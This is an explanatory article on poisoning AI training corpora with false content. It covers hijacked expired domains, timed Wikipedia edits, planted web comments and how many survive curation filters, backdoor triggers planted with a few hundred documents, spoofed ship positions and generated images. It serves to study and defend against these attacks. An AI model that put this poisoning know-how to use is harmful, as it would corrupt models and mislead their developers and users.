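# Data poisoning by false content: how training corpora are made to misdescribe the world, and how that is detected

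## How does changing what data says differ from tampering with files?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and the collection of documents, images or records it learns from is its training corpus. To build a language model, a developer gathers an enormous quantity of text, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that text well. The model picks up facts from the text, such as where Lisbon is or which two medicines a patient should not combine, without anyone entering them individually. Much of the corpus behind a chatbot or an image generator comes from the public web and was made by strangers, and its billions of items are too many to check by hand.

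Data poisoning means deliberately influencing training data so that the resulting model errs in a way the adversary wants. One broad method, file-level tampering, alters, replaces or deletes stored data after someone has collected or published it. The other, content-level manipulation, leaves the files alone. The adversary gets something false published where a collector will find it, and the corpus ends up with an accurate copy of a false document.

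Security engineers have good tools against tampering, but those tools do very little against a well-formed falsehood. Knowing how a web page ends up in a model's training data, and where someone could interfere along the way, helps explain why.

### From web page to trained model

The path starts with publication. A site's owner decides what appears on a page, but rarely alone. Volunteers edit wikis, readers leave comments, and anyone who buys a lapsed domain name takes over its addresses. The next step is collection, in which a crawler (a program that fetches pages automatically) copies the page. The organisation that runs the crawler, called the curator, chooses which addresses it visits and when.

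Curators distribute datasets in one of two forms, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies a different weakness in each. Some curators publish a snapshot, a stored copy of the content, as Wikipedia and the petabyte-scale web archive Common Crawl do. Others publish only an index, a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each, and every user downloads the items afresh. LAION-5B is an index of five billion image addresses, because storing and distributing several hundred terabytes of other people's pictures would be expensive and would raise copyright and privacy problems. Unlike a snapshot, which fixes the content at one moment, an index fixes only the addresses, so whoever later controls an address decides what the next downloader receives.

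The developer then curates the raw pages into a corpus, which includes extracting text, filtering out junk, removing duplicates, sometimes rewriting, and mixing sources in chosen proportions. An outsider has no direct access to this step, but the developer's choices determine which poisoned documents survive.

Language models are usually trained in stages, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge amount of raw internet data. Post-training uses far less data, of higher quality. People write answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of its outputs, and further training rewards the kind of output they preferred. Poisoned data could also enter through these people,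 since developers may recruit large numbers of them. Different organisations often carry out different steps. A firm that adapts someone else's pretrained model relies on a corpus it hasn't seen, and Vassilev and colleagues note that few developers publish key details of their sources.

Many chatbots also use live retrieval, which fetches web pages while the system is answering and adds their text to the question without changing the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues therefore distinguish an attacker who controls training data from one who controls documents that the system reads at run time. If somebody corrects a false page, a system that retrieves it live gets the corrected text at its next lookup, but a model that learned the falsehood in training keeps it until the developer retrains the model. So a chatbot repeating a false claim with web search switched on is poor evidence that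 anyone poisoned its training corpus.

### Four questions about one record

Talk of "trustworthy data" tends to run together four questions that one can ask about any record in a corpus:

1. Are the bytes the same as they were at some earlier moment?
2. Did the record come from the source it names?
3. Is its label right? (The label is whatever the dataset attaches to the record: a caption, a category, a date, a language.)
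4. Is what it states true?

Whether a file is unaltered, whether its source is correctly named and whether its content is true are separate questions. A press photograph can arrive with its bytes intact and its photographer correctly named, but with the caption of a different picture. If somebody quietly corrects a mistake in a copy of an article, the copy is no longer identical to the original, but it is now accurate.

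A cryptographic hash can detect tampering with files. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one comma gives a completely different number, and nobody knows how to construct two files that share one. A dataset's maintainer computes *h* = *H*(*x*) for a file *x* and stores the result. Anyone who later downloads a file *x′* from the same address computes *H*(*x′*) and keeps the file only if the two hashes match. A match shows that *x′* is the file the maintainer hashed. It doesn't show who wrote the file, and any false content already in *x* when it was hashed will pass the check.

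A digital signature addresses the second question. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The signature depends on both the secret key and the file's hash, so anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. An organisation called a certificate authority vouches for who owns the key. A signature can still mislead if a thief signs with a stolen key or an honest signer is mistaken about the file's content.

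A dataset manifest lists each item's address, its label and ideally its hash. If the maintainer signs the whole list, users can confirm that nobody has since added, dropped or relabelled an entry. This only partly helps with the third question, because it confirms which label the maintainer attached, whether or not that label is correct. The protection also depends on what the hashes cover. Carlini and colleagues point out that the maintainers of LAION-5B had released hashes of the text of each address and caption but not of the picture found at the address, so the picture could change without changing any of the hashes.

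Content credentials, defined in the *Content Credentials* specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards organisation, combine several of these guarantees for one file. A publishing tool gathers statements about the file, such as its origin and any edits, and binds them with a signature into a C2PA manifest (which describes a single file, unlike a dataset manifest). Trust in the manifest depends on who signed it, so C2PA (2025) describes lists of trusted signers and trusted time-stamp authorities. A trusted time-stamp adds what C2PA's implementation guidance calls "proof of existence" at a given time. Credentials are usually embedded in picture and video files, but version 2.4 of the specification also covers plain text and web pages, for which PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*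 offers working code.

None of these methods answers the fourth question, and the organisations that promote them acknowledge this. EBU (2025), a report from the European Broadcasting Union, distinguishes between giving journalists tools to check whether content is correct and guaranteeing that it comes from a trusted source. C2PA does the second. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with partner agencies, repeats the caution that this metadata alone is not enough to determine whether content is "true".

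An invented case shows how the checks behave together. A local newspaper publishes a page under the headline "Mill Bridge closed until spring". Mill Bridge is open, and traffic crosses it all day. The newspaper signs its pages and attaches content credentials with a trusted time-stamp. A dataset maintainer collects the page, labels it "local news, English, 3 March", stores its hash and signs the manifest. Some months later a developer downloads the page and runs every check:

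- The hash matches, so nobody has altered the page since the maintainer collected it.
- The signature is valid, so the newspaper's key signed these exact bytes.
- The entry agrees with the signed manifest, and the label happens to be right as well. It is local news, in English, from 3 March.
- The content credentials name the newspaper as signer, and the time-stamp confirms the date.

The page goes into the corpus with a spotless record, and the model reads that the bridge is closed.

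There are several ways a news page could come to describe an open bridge as closed. Somebody may have sent the newsroom a forged council notice, stolen an editor's login or bribed the editor. The reporter may have confused two bridges. Or the bridge may have closed and reopened a week later, so that the page was true on 3 March but misleads anyone who reads it in June. The bytes would be identical in all of these cases, so a developer needs evidence from outside the file to find the error, such as the highway authority's log, a traffic camera or a person standing on the bridge.

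Signing still helps. An adversary who wants to exploit the newspaper's credibility has to deceive or subvert the newspaper itself, because a lookalike page on another site would lack its signature. And if the newspaper has printed a string of falsehoods, the developer can find and remove everything signed with its key, although someone has to discover the falsehoods first.

### New contents at an old address

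Carlini and colleagues examined one attack of each kind. Hashes can stop one of them, which the researchers call split-view poisoning, but not the other.

Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and choose what every address under it serves. A dataset distributed as an index of image addresses and captions still points to those addresses, so people who download it later can get different pictures from the ones the curator saw. The attacker can't change the captions, which are stored in the index, but can put a wrong picture under a fixed caption. In terms of the four questions, the attacker makes a label false by changing bytes.

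To find out how much of real datasets an attacker could take over in this way, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned web images. They looked up each domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups returned nothing. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar was offering it for sale. Figures for five of the datasets follow.

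| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

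The paper is slightly inconsistent about how much of each of the ten datasets an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. Its text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, while its table gives 0.01% to 0.61%. Even $60 a year would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a share that was sufficient for some kinds of poisoning in earlier experiments.

Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while Carlini and colleagues were doing their research, and on that day someone could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and domains had expired in the meantime.

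An attack on an old index harms only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains, so the researchers also measured how many downloads took place. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request with a "not found" error, and logged the requests, about 15 million a month. Most came from ordinary crawlers and casual visitors. The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and if at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. By this strict standard, they saw more than 800 downloads in six months, each of which they could have poisoned.

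To test whether the substitution would have worked, the researchers trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, with poisoned ones. The model then put a chosen image in the wrong category in 60% of trials. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, searching for domains that had changed hands and whose images had changed too. In CC-3M, where they had the original files, they compared images by visual similarity and found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was weaker because nobody had saved the original bytes. Millions of domains hosted at least one modified image, so they could inspect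 only a sample of a few thousand by hand.

If the maintainer records a hash of each picture at collection, the downloader can discard any picture that does not match, which stops split-view poisoning completely. Yet of the ten datasets, only the two oldest face collections, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with such hashes, and most of the scripts people used to download them did not check the hashes.

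Checking images against their original hashes can also discard many harmless ones, as CC-3M illustrates. Of its 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Site owners had re-encoded, cropped, resized or replaced the other 1.8 million. Strict checking would discard about 62% of the images still available, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of these images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that matches it. Hashes cannot distinguish hostile changes from innocent ones, so even against file tampering, where they work best, they provide security only by excluding both.

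Maintainers responded, and by the 2024 version of the paper, six of the datasets (CC-3M, the larger Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B) were distributing SHA-256 hashes of the image contents. Carlini and colleagues also added an option for verifying these hashes to img2dataset, the download tool behind roughly three quarters of the requests they had logged. But they list three other datasets, including Falcon RefinedWeb, that were released without hashes after the first version of the paper.

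### A faithful copy of a false page

In the other attack, frontrunning poisoning, the attacker never owns the page. Carlini and colleagues studied it on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and which developers value highly. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential early language model. Vandalism is common on Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo it within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before any dataset includes it.

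Developers, however, train on official snapshots, which Wikipedia makes twice a month, rather than on the live site. If a false edit is on the page when it is copied, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site ten minutes later. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually use public records to predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour.

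The researchers then estimated how often a well-timed malicious edit would end up in the snapshot. An edit fails if it is made after the article has been copied, or so early that an editor reverts it before then. They used eighteen months of edit history to measure how quickly editors revert changes (roughly 35% of reversions took more than 30 minutes). For each article, they calculated the chance that the edit would still be in place when the article was copied, counting it as zero if the edit would have come too late. The average across all English Wikipedia articles was 6.5%.

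This number is an estimate from records of past behaviour, since the researchers made no edits. They took the pessimistic end of each timing estimate and assumed a single attempt per article, and both choices lower the figure. But they left out blocks and rate limits, which would stop anyone from editing on that scale, and they say that nobody is likely to reach such a share. The estimate is better read as the chance that one well-timed false edit to a typical article ends up in the snapshot. Of 35 smaller Wikipedias in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

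A hash of the snapshot will match on every download for years, and a signature from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, would be genuine, because nobody altered the file. The snapshot is an exact copy of a page that was already wrong when the copy was made, as with the newspaper and its bridge.

Carlini and colleagues therefore propose two defences against this attack that rely on timing and human moderation. The first is to copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker has to keep a false edit in place throughout. If moderators take an average time Δ to spot vandalism and the copying lasts *T*, this protects a fraction 1 − Δ/*T* of the articles. With their figures of 2.5 and 24 hours, that is about 89.5%. The second is to hold the snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Lengthening the wait from five minutes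 to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as many would remain uncorrected.

Both depend on an editor noticing that the edit is false. Waiting longer achieves little where few editors are watching, or where the falsehood looks plausible to those who are. The researchers disclosed the problem to Wikimedia, whose staff acknowledged it, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. In May 2025 the NSA guidance still described twice-monthly snapshots at known times.

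### What the official guidance asks for

That guidance comes from the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the notice that accompanied it on 22 May, recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The guidance uses both attacks from Carlini and colleagues as its main examples of risk in web-scale data.

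The agencies give exact advice on integrity, and an engineer could implement most of it in software without knowing what the data is about. They say curators should attach a hash to every piece of raw data, and users should verify it at download and discard whatever fails. The original version of a dataset should carry a signature, and each person who revises it should sign the revision. A log that allows additions but no silent changes should record the path the data follows. If the database's certificate fails its check when a training run begins, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

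The document uses a definition of data integrity from the US intelligence community, under which integrity is the degree to which data can be trusted because of its provenance, its lineage and its conformance with rules about how it relates to other data. This definition does not require data to be true, so the page about Mill Bridge has excellent integrity under it.

The agencies list "data poisoning via inaccurate information" as a separate risk and give different advice for it. They say organisations should remove inaccurate information "to the extent feasible", check facts, compare sources and track provenance. Organisations might also add clean data to outnumber the bad, though the agencies expect this to help only if there are few poisoned examples. For builders of large general-purpose models, the agencies concede that it is impractical at present to prescribe precise methods for filtering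 out false material, and they call the work "a best-effort endeavor".

Even integrity tools work poorly on data taken straight from a web crawl, because nobody holds an original version to hash against and no curator reverts bad edits. The agencies repeat a suggestion from Carlini and colleagues to trust an item, such as a captioned picture, only when it appears on many different websites. This makes poisoning harder, but it also discards anything recorded on only one site and helps an adversary who can publish the same falsehood widely. The agencies advise organisations that can't vet crawled data to avoid it until some "trust infrastructure" exists. If that means signatures and credentials, it would still let the bridge page in.

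NIST's taxonomy, whose current edition dates from March 2025, makes the same distinction. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset providers publish hashes and that downloaders verify them, as "a basic integrity check" against hijacked domains. They write that finding poisoned data in a large corpus by filtering "may be very difficult". Most of the filters they survey detect examples that differ statistically from the rest, but a false news page may differ from a true one only in the fact it reports.

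## How does false content get into a training corpus?

Publishing a falsehood is easier than getting it into a training corpus. A crawler has to fetch the page, and the text then has to pass curation, which discards most of what crawlers collect. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a language model released with its training data and tools. Its developers kept 9.7 billion of the 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents they started with. An adversary can get text to crawlers in several ways, which differ mainly in who could stop it.

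### Pages the adversary owns

Anyone with a little money can register a domain name and publish on it without an editor's approval. Getting a crawler to visit is harder. Many developers rely on the same archive, Common Crawl, which cites a 2024 count showing that 64% of 47 language models used some filtered version of its data. But its main crawl engineer told the Mozilla Foundation that the archive is "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses that exist.

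Sebastian Nagel, who works on Common Crawl's crawler, described how it chooses pages in a mailing-list reply to Hugo's *Mixture of questions* (2023). The crawler finds addresses through links on public pages and through sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. Each domain gets a quota of pages based on its rank in the network of links between domains. Domains are ranked by harmonic centrality, *H*(*v*) = Σ 1/*d*(*v*, *u*), where *d*(*v*, *u*) is the number of links on the shortest path between domains *v* and *u*, and the sum runs over all domains *u* other than *v*. A domain scores well if it is a few clicks from many others. According to Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, harmonic centrality is harder to inflate with artificial links than PageRank, an older measure that spam pages can exploit by linking to one another.

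A new site that nobody links to will probably have few of its pages archived, however many it publishes, but this can change. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reports in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language site of Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network, in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap. Buying a lapsed domain is another way to get pages archived, because other sites still link to it. Carlini and colleagues note that criminals already buy such domains for the trust attached to them.

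Many pages controlled by people who want to spread false content never reach a training corpus. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, checked eight public addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving machine-generated text to crawlers. Some of this text is nonsense meant to waste a crawler's time, and some is fluent and deliberately wrong. The Common Crawl archive had stored such text from only three of the eight addresses, with 564 distinct documents in the first half of 2026. Among the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one returned only rate-limit errors, and one had no record in the archive.

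Common Crawl could block this route by dropping a domain, and a developer could block it with a blocklist like the one Olmo 3's developers used for spam and adult sites. Either would first have to know that the domain is bad.

### Pages that belong to someone else

A comment box lets a stranger add text to a page that already has links and is already being crawled. The adversary needs an open form, or sometimes an account, and the site's owner can intervene by moderating comments or requiring a login. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found 372,883 pages with comment systems in one sample of Common Crawl. Of these, 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without an account. WordPress, a widely used publishing program, accounted for 85% of the comment pages, so its default settings have a large effect on how many pages are exposed.

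Forums and wikis are far less open. In the same sample, only 41 of 1,651 pages built with the forum software phpBB took posts without an account, as did 26 of 1,131 built with MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia and many smaller wikis. On the rest, an adversary needs an account, which moderators can suspend.

Wikipedia itself is more open, and a well-timed false edit can end up in one of its snapshots, but Wikipedia supplies only a small part of a modern corpus. Together with its sister project Wikibooks, it accounts for 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents in Olmo 3's data pool, or 0.067%.

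### Preprints and reprints

A preprint server such as arXiv publishes research papers before peer review. Uploading one generally takes an account and a manuscript that looks like research. Moderators can reject a submission, but they do not repeat the study. Academic PDFs and arXiv papers together make up about 1% of the documents in Olmo 3's pool and 14% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the final training mix. The token share is higher partly because papers are long. The developers also increased arXiv from 21.4 billion tokens in the pool to 50.8 billion in the mix, while cutting the crawled web from 8.14 trillion to 4.51 trillion. A false paper on arXiv would therefore have more weight in training than a false web page of the same length. Graf and colleagues did not estimate how often a false paper would get through.

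An adversary who wants to republish a false claim widely needs money or willing publishers. They might run a network of sites, pay a press-release service, or send the claim to outlets that reprint material without checking it. Each copy gives crawlers another chance to find the claim, and no single site owner can take down every copy.

The main obstacle is deduplication, the removal of repeated documents during curation. After Olmo 3's developers applied their first filters, 67% of the remaining documents were exact copies. They deleted those, then looked for near-copies, such as the same article with different sites' headers and footers, and kept only the most recently crawled version of each. This procedure reduces a thousand reprints of an article to one document, but it doesn't remove articles that make the same claim in different words. Keeping the newest version helps when a publisher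 has corrected a page between crawls, but it would also keep a recent false copy in place of an older true original.

Not all developers treat copies this way. The Olmo 3 paper cites earlier research in which a high number of duplicates was a weak sign of quality. A pipeline that selected documents by duplicate count would favor text that had been republished many times.

### How much planted text survives

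Graf and colleagues followed comments through this whole process, and theirs is the best available estimate of how much planted text survives curation. They write the probability that text planted by a given route ends up in the corpus as a product:

*P*(include) = *P*(injectable) × *P*(captured) × *P*(not filtered)

*P*(injectable) is the chance that the adversary can place text on a page drawn at random from the crawl. *P*(captured) is the chance that the planted text appears in the plain text the developer extracts from the page. *P*(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the filters with the planted text in it. Each term is conditional on the steps before it, and all three depend on the route and on the developer's pipeline.

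The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive for signs of a comment system, which gave them the first term. To avoid harming real sites, they edited their own copies of pages with comments, replacing the comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in total. They then ran the pages through the text extractor and filters behind Olmo 3's corpus. The right-hand column below applies their percentages to a million crawled pages.

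| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and multiplying all the factors gives about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Deduplication made no difference to the result.

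The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a short planted comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Similarly, Olmo 3's rule-based and language filters kept about 15% of all crawled documents, and the corresponding filters kept about 12% of the pages with planted comments. The two sets of filters were not identical, but neither comparison suggests that the filters were catching the planted text itself.

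An adversary who wants *n* poisoned documents in the corpus has to try *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is *P*(include). Graf and colleagues use *n* = 250 as an example because Souly and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour, activated by a trigger phrase, with that many documents. At *p* = 0.13%, the adversary would have to try about 190,000 pages, but that total includes pages without comments, which the adversary could skip. About 4% of texts planted on pages with comments survive (0.719 × 0.055), so roughly 6,300 successfully posted comments would be enough. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) gives the size of that crawl as 2.16 billion pages, of which about 73 million (3.4%) would have comments.

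Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of documents. The comparison is rough, because the 0.13% figure is for an adversary who comments on every page that has comments, and it counts affected pages rather than words. A planted comment is a few dozen words, while the average Wikipedia document in Olmo 3's pool is about 550 tokens. On the other hand, 0.13% is a share of the raw crawl and 0.067% is a share of the filtered pool, and measuring both against the filtered pool would make the comments look more significant. The comparison is less useful than the finding that comments give an outsider access to ordinary sites on every subject, most of which have no equivalent of Wikipedia's volunteers.

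### Why advertisements fail

Online advertising seems unlikely to get false text into Common Crawl, even though strangers can buy space on other people's pages and site owners usually don't approve each advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. 93% of the slots held only an empty placeholder. A site typically leaves a gap in the page and includes a script that auctions the space when a reader opens the page. Common Crawl stores the page without running its scripts, so the auction never happens.

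Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with an automated browser. Most of the ad slots now filled, but 76% filled with an iframe, an embedded page whose contents the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. Another 6% of the slots contained text, but it consisted of suggested search topics from Google and stray fragments of code, none of it written by an advertiser.

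Scripts have also kept propaganda out of Common Crawl by accident. DFRLab found that the archive had saved many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, without their articles, because the sites used scripts to load them. Paid press releases on the same sites did not depend on scripts, and Common Crawl archived them in full. Graf and colleagues tested only automatically placed advertisements, not sponsored articles. Paying for an article that is included directly in the page is therefore a route they did not test, and it may well work.

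### What automatic rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before they train on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this would remove poison by taking pages that had already passed every filter and asking GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They tried four kinds of planted text, each on between 257 and 310 pages:

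- Strings of random characters, meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, survived on 1.2% of pages.
- Text that repeated a question word for word, meant to teach a model to leak its instructions, survived on 1.0%.
- In harmful questions and answers with a trigger attached, the trigger survived on 6.7% of pages but the harmful content on 70.0%.
- Claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived on 65.3%.

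A good paraphrase changes the words and keeps the meaning. Random characters and odd trigger strings have no meaning to keep, so they disappear. A paraphrase should preserve a false claim in fluent prose, so it is perhaps surprising that a third of the claims went missing. The claims here were matters of preference, such as whether Citroen makes better cars than Renault, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rewriting model would correct plain factual errors more often.

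### How far the estimate can be trusted

The estimate is based on replacing a comment in a stored copy of a page, and its largest gap is the assumption that the live site would have accepted the new comment and kept it until the crawler came. A spam filter or a moderator may remove it first. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that their count of pages with comments may be too high for this reason, because an archived page does not show what protections the server has.

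The counts are also hard to reconcile, and this alone could make the 0.13% estimate of inclusion probability wrong by a factor of four. If 3.4% of pages are comment pages and only 23% of those accept comments without an account, an adversary without accounts has an inclusion probability of about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. But the 23% comes from a separate sample of 100 archive files. At the December crawl's average of 21,600 pages per file, the 372,883 comment pages in that sample would be about 17% of all pages, and those that accept comments without an account would be nearly 4%. On those numbers, 0.13% is about right even for an adversary without accounts.

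Graf and colleagues also used a single open pipeline, but how much false content gets through depends heavily on the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues collected text from Poison Fountain, a service that generates deliberately wrong documents for crawlers. Human annotators found at least one error in 70% of the text documents they checked. Zhang and colleagues then ran the text through their reconstructions of three public recipes for turning Common Crawl into training data. The C4 recipe kept 50.8% of the text, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and DCLM's kept 0.1%. These differences were unrelated to accuracy, since most of the rejected documents failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, and genuine technical documentation failed that rule even more often.

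Unlike Graf and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues also observed text from a live site in a finished corpus. In 2025, Common Crawl archived 53 pages from a site that generates endless nonsense to trap crawlers. Two of the crawls involved captured 36 of those pages, and the researchers found one of the 36 in the parts of FineWeb built from those two crawls. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters had predicted a survival rate of 3.0%, or about one page in 36. One page is very little evidence, but it suggests that simulated filtering is roughly accurate.

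None of this applies directly to the large commercial developers, who run their own crawlers and filters and don't publish the details. DFRLab found nearly 10,000 archived pages from one Russian propaganda site in Common Crawl's 2023 crawls, but could not get a large model from Meta to reproduce any of the site's text. Meta may have filtered the site out, or the model may have been trained on the pages without memorising them.

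### Languages with little text online

Graf and colleagues warn that the risk may be greater for people who build models in languages other than English, because an adversary can more easily saturate a small body of text. Their estimate does not cover those languages, since the pipeline they tested discards pages that are not in English. Corpora in some of these languages are much smaller. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) combines three sources of Somali text, including Wikipedia, which hold 1.37 million documents before deduplication. A thousand planted pages would make up 0.07% of that collection, while an adversary would need more than seven million to reach the same share of Olmo 3's pool.

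Adding more datasets to a corpus helps less against false content when those datasets come from the same crawls. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a model built mainly for Tamil, reports that most public Tamil web datasets came from the same few crawls. The model's Tamil sources appeared to contain 65.5 billion tokens, but 18.6 billion were left after near-duplicate removal and admission checks. In one large dataset, CulturaX, 44% of the text was in groups of matching documents that also included documents from another, OSCAR. A false page that a crawler has captured once can turn up in several apparently separate datasets without further work by the adversary. A developer who merges those datasets without removing duplicates will train on that page several times.

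## How can images, maps and sensor records show a false state of the world?

Photographs, maps, medical scans and instrument logs in training corpora can also be false, though people often trust them more than a stranger's web page because a machine made them. A camera registers only the light that reaches it, and a satellite-navigation receiver computes a position only from the radio signals it picks up. An adversary can therefore arrange the scene in front of the sensor or send the sensor a false signal. An adversary can also generate or edit the picture before anyone publishes it. In each case, the collector still receives a well-formed file that matches its hash.

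### Staged scenes

Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies moored dummy landing craft in English harbours to mislead German reconnaissance. A photograph of a dummy is genuine, and its date, place and shadows are correct. The error occurs when somebody labels the object "landing craft". Camouflage causes the opposite error, in which the label leaves out something that was there.

Those dummies were meant for human analysts, and documented cases of decoys aimed at training data are hard to find. The nearest published work concerns road scenes. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an attack in which graffiti triggered a hidden behaviour in a driving model trained on images and text. At a poison rate of 2.5%, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average, with no false activations. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model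 for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a reflection triggered models such as Qwen2-VL to give answers long enough to delay a driving decision. In both cases, researchers trained the models on poisoned data in the laboratory. Anyone could paint graffiti on a real wall, but neither experiment shows that staged scenes have entered a training corpus.

### False positions at sea

Large ships must broadcast their identity, position, speed and course over a radio network called the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and tracking websites publish the data. Early on 19 June 2021, one of these sites, Marine Traffic, showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching Sevastopol in Russian-occupied Crimea. Bateman (2021) reported in *HMS Defender* that a live webcam showed both ships docked in Odessa, roughly 300 km away. The false track came within two nautical miles of the Russian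 naval base, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*. Days later Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots.

UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory (2021) reported that more than 100 warships had appeared at apparently false positions since August 2020. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who uncovered many of the false tracks, told KENW (2021) that somebody had taken trouble to make them look plausible. Nobody has established who was responsible. The tracks misled a public website and its viewers, but the reports mention no model trained on them.

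In those cases somebody apparently inserted invented messages into the data. In GPS spoofing, by contrast, a transmitter overpowers the real satellite signals with counterfeit ones, so the ship's own receiver computes a wrong position and its AIS transponder broadcasts that position as usual. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched for this in the records of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They found 31 hotspots, 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing, and outside reports corroborated 13 of those. Off Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to jump to the same airport in Jordan.

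Raymaker and colleagues flagged 2,663 vessels, or about 0.7%, for a total of 31,328 hours. These counts suggest how much bad data a model trained to predict shipping might take in from an unfiltered feed, though the researchers did not train one. Some of the flagged vessels had faulty transponders or shared an identity number with another ship, which inflates the counts, but the method also misses small displacements and short episodes.

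### Generated and edited images

In 2021 Zhao and colleagues produced false satellite images of a Tacoma neighbourhood. They transferred visual patterns from Beijing onto a map of the real neighbourhood, according to the University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021). The Debrief's *The Growing Threat of "Deepfake Geography"* reports that they used CycleGAN, a program that learns to give one set of images the appearance of another. The Beijing version had taller buildings and long shadows, and a second version, based on Seattle, had low buildings and greenery. GIJN notes that the roads and building locations remained similar in both, so comparing either one with a street map would reveal little. The summary in *Deepfake geography?* describes how the study made and detected such images, but not what a mapping model would learn from them.

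Altered medical scans can deceive radiologists. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained one image generator to add lung tumours to CT scans and another to remove them. Without mentioning the tampering, they asked three radiologists to diagnose 80 scans, of which 30 had added tumours, 30 had tumours removed and 20 were authentic. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and declared 94% of those with removed tumours healthy.

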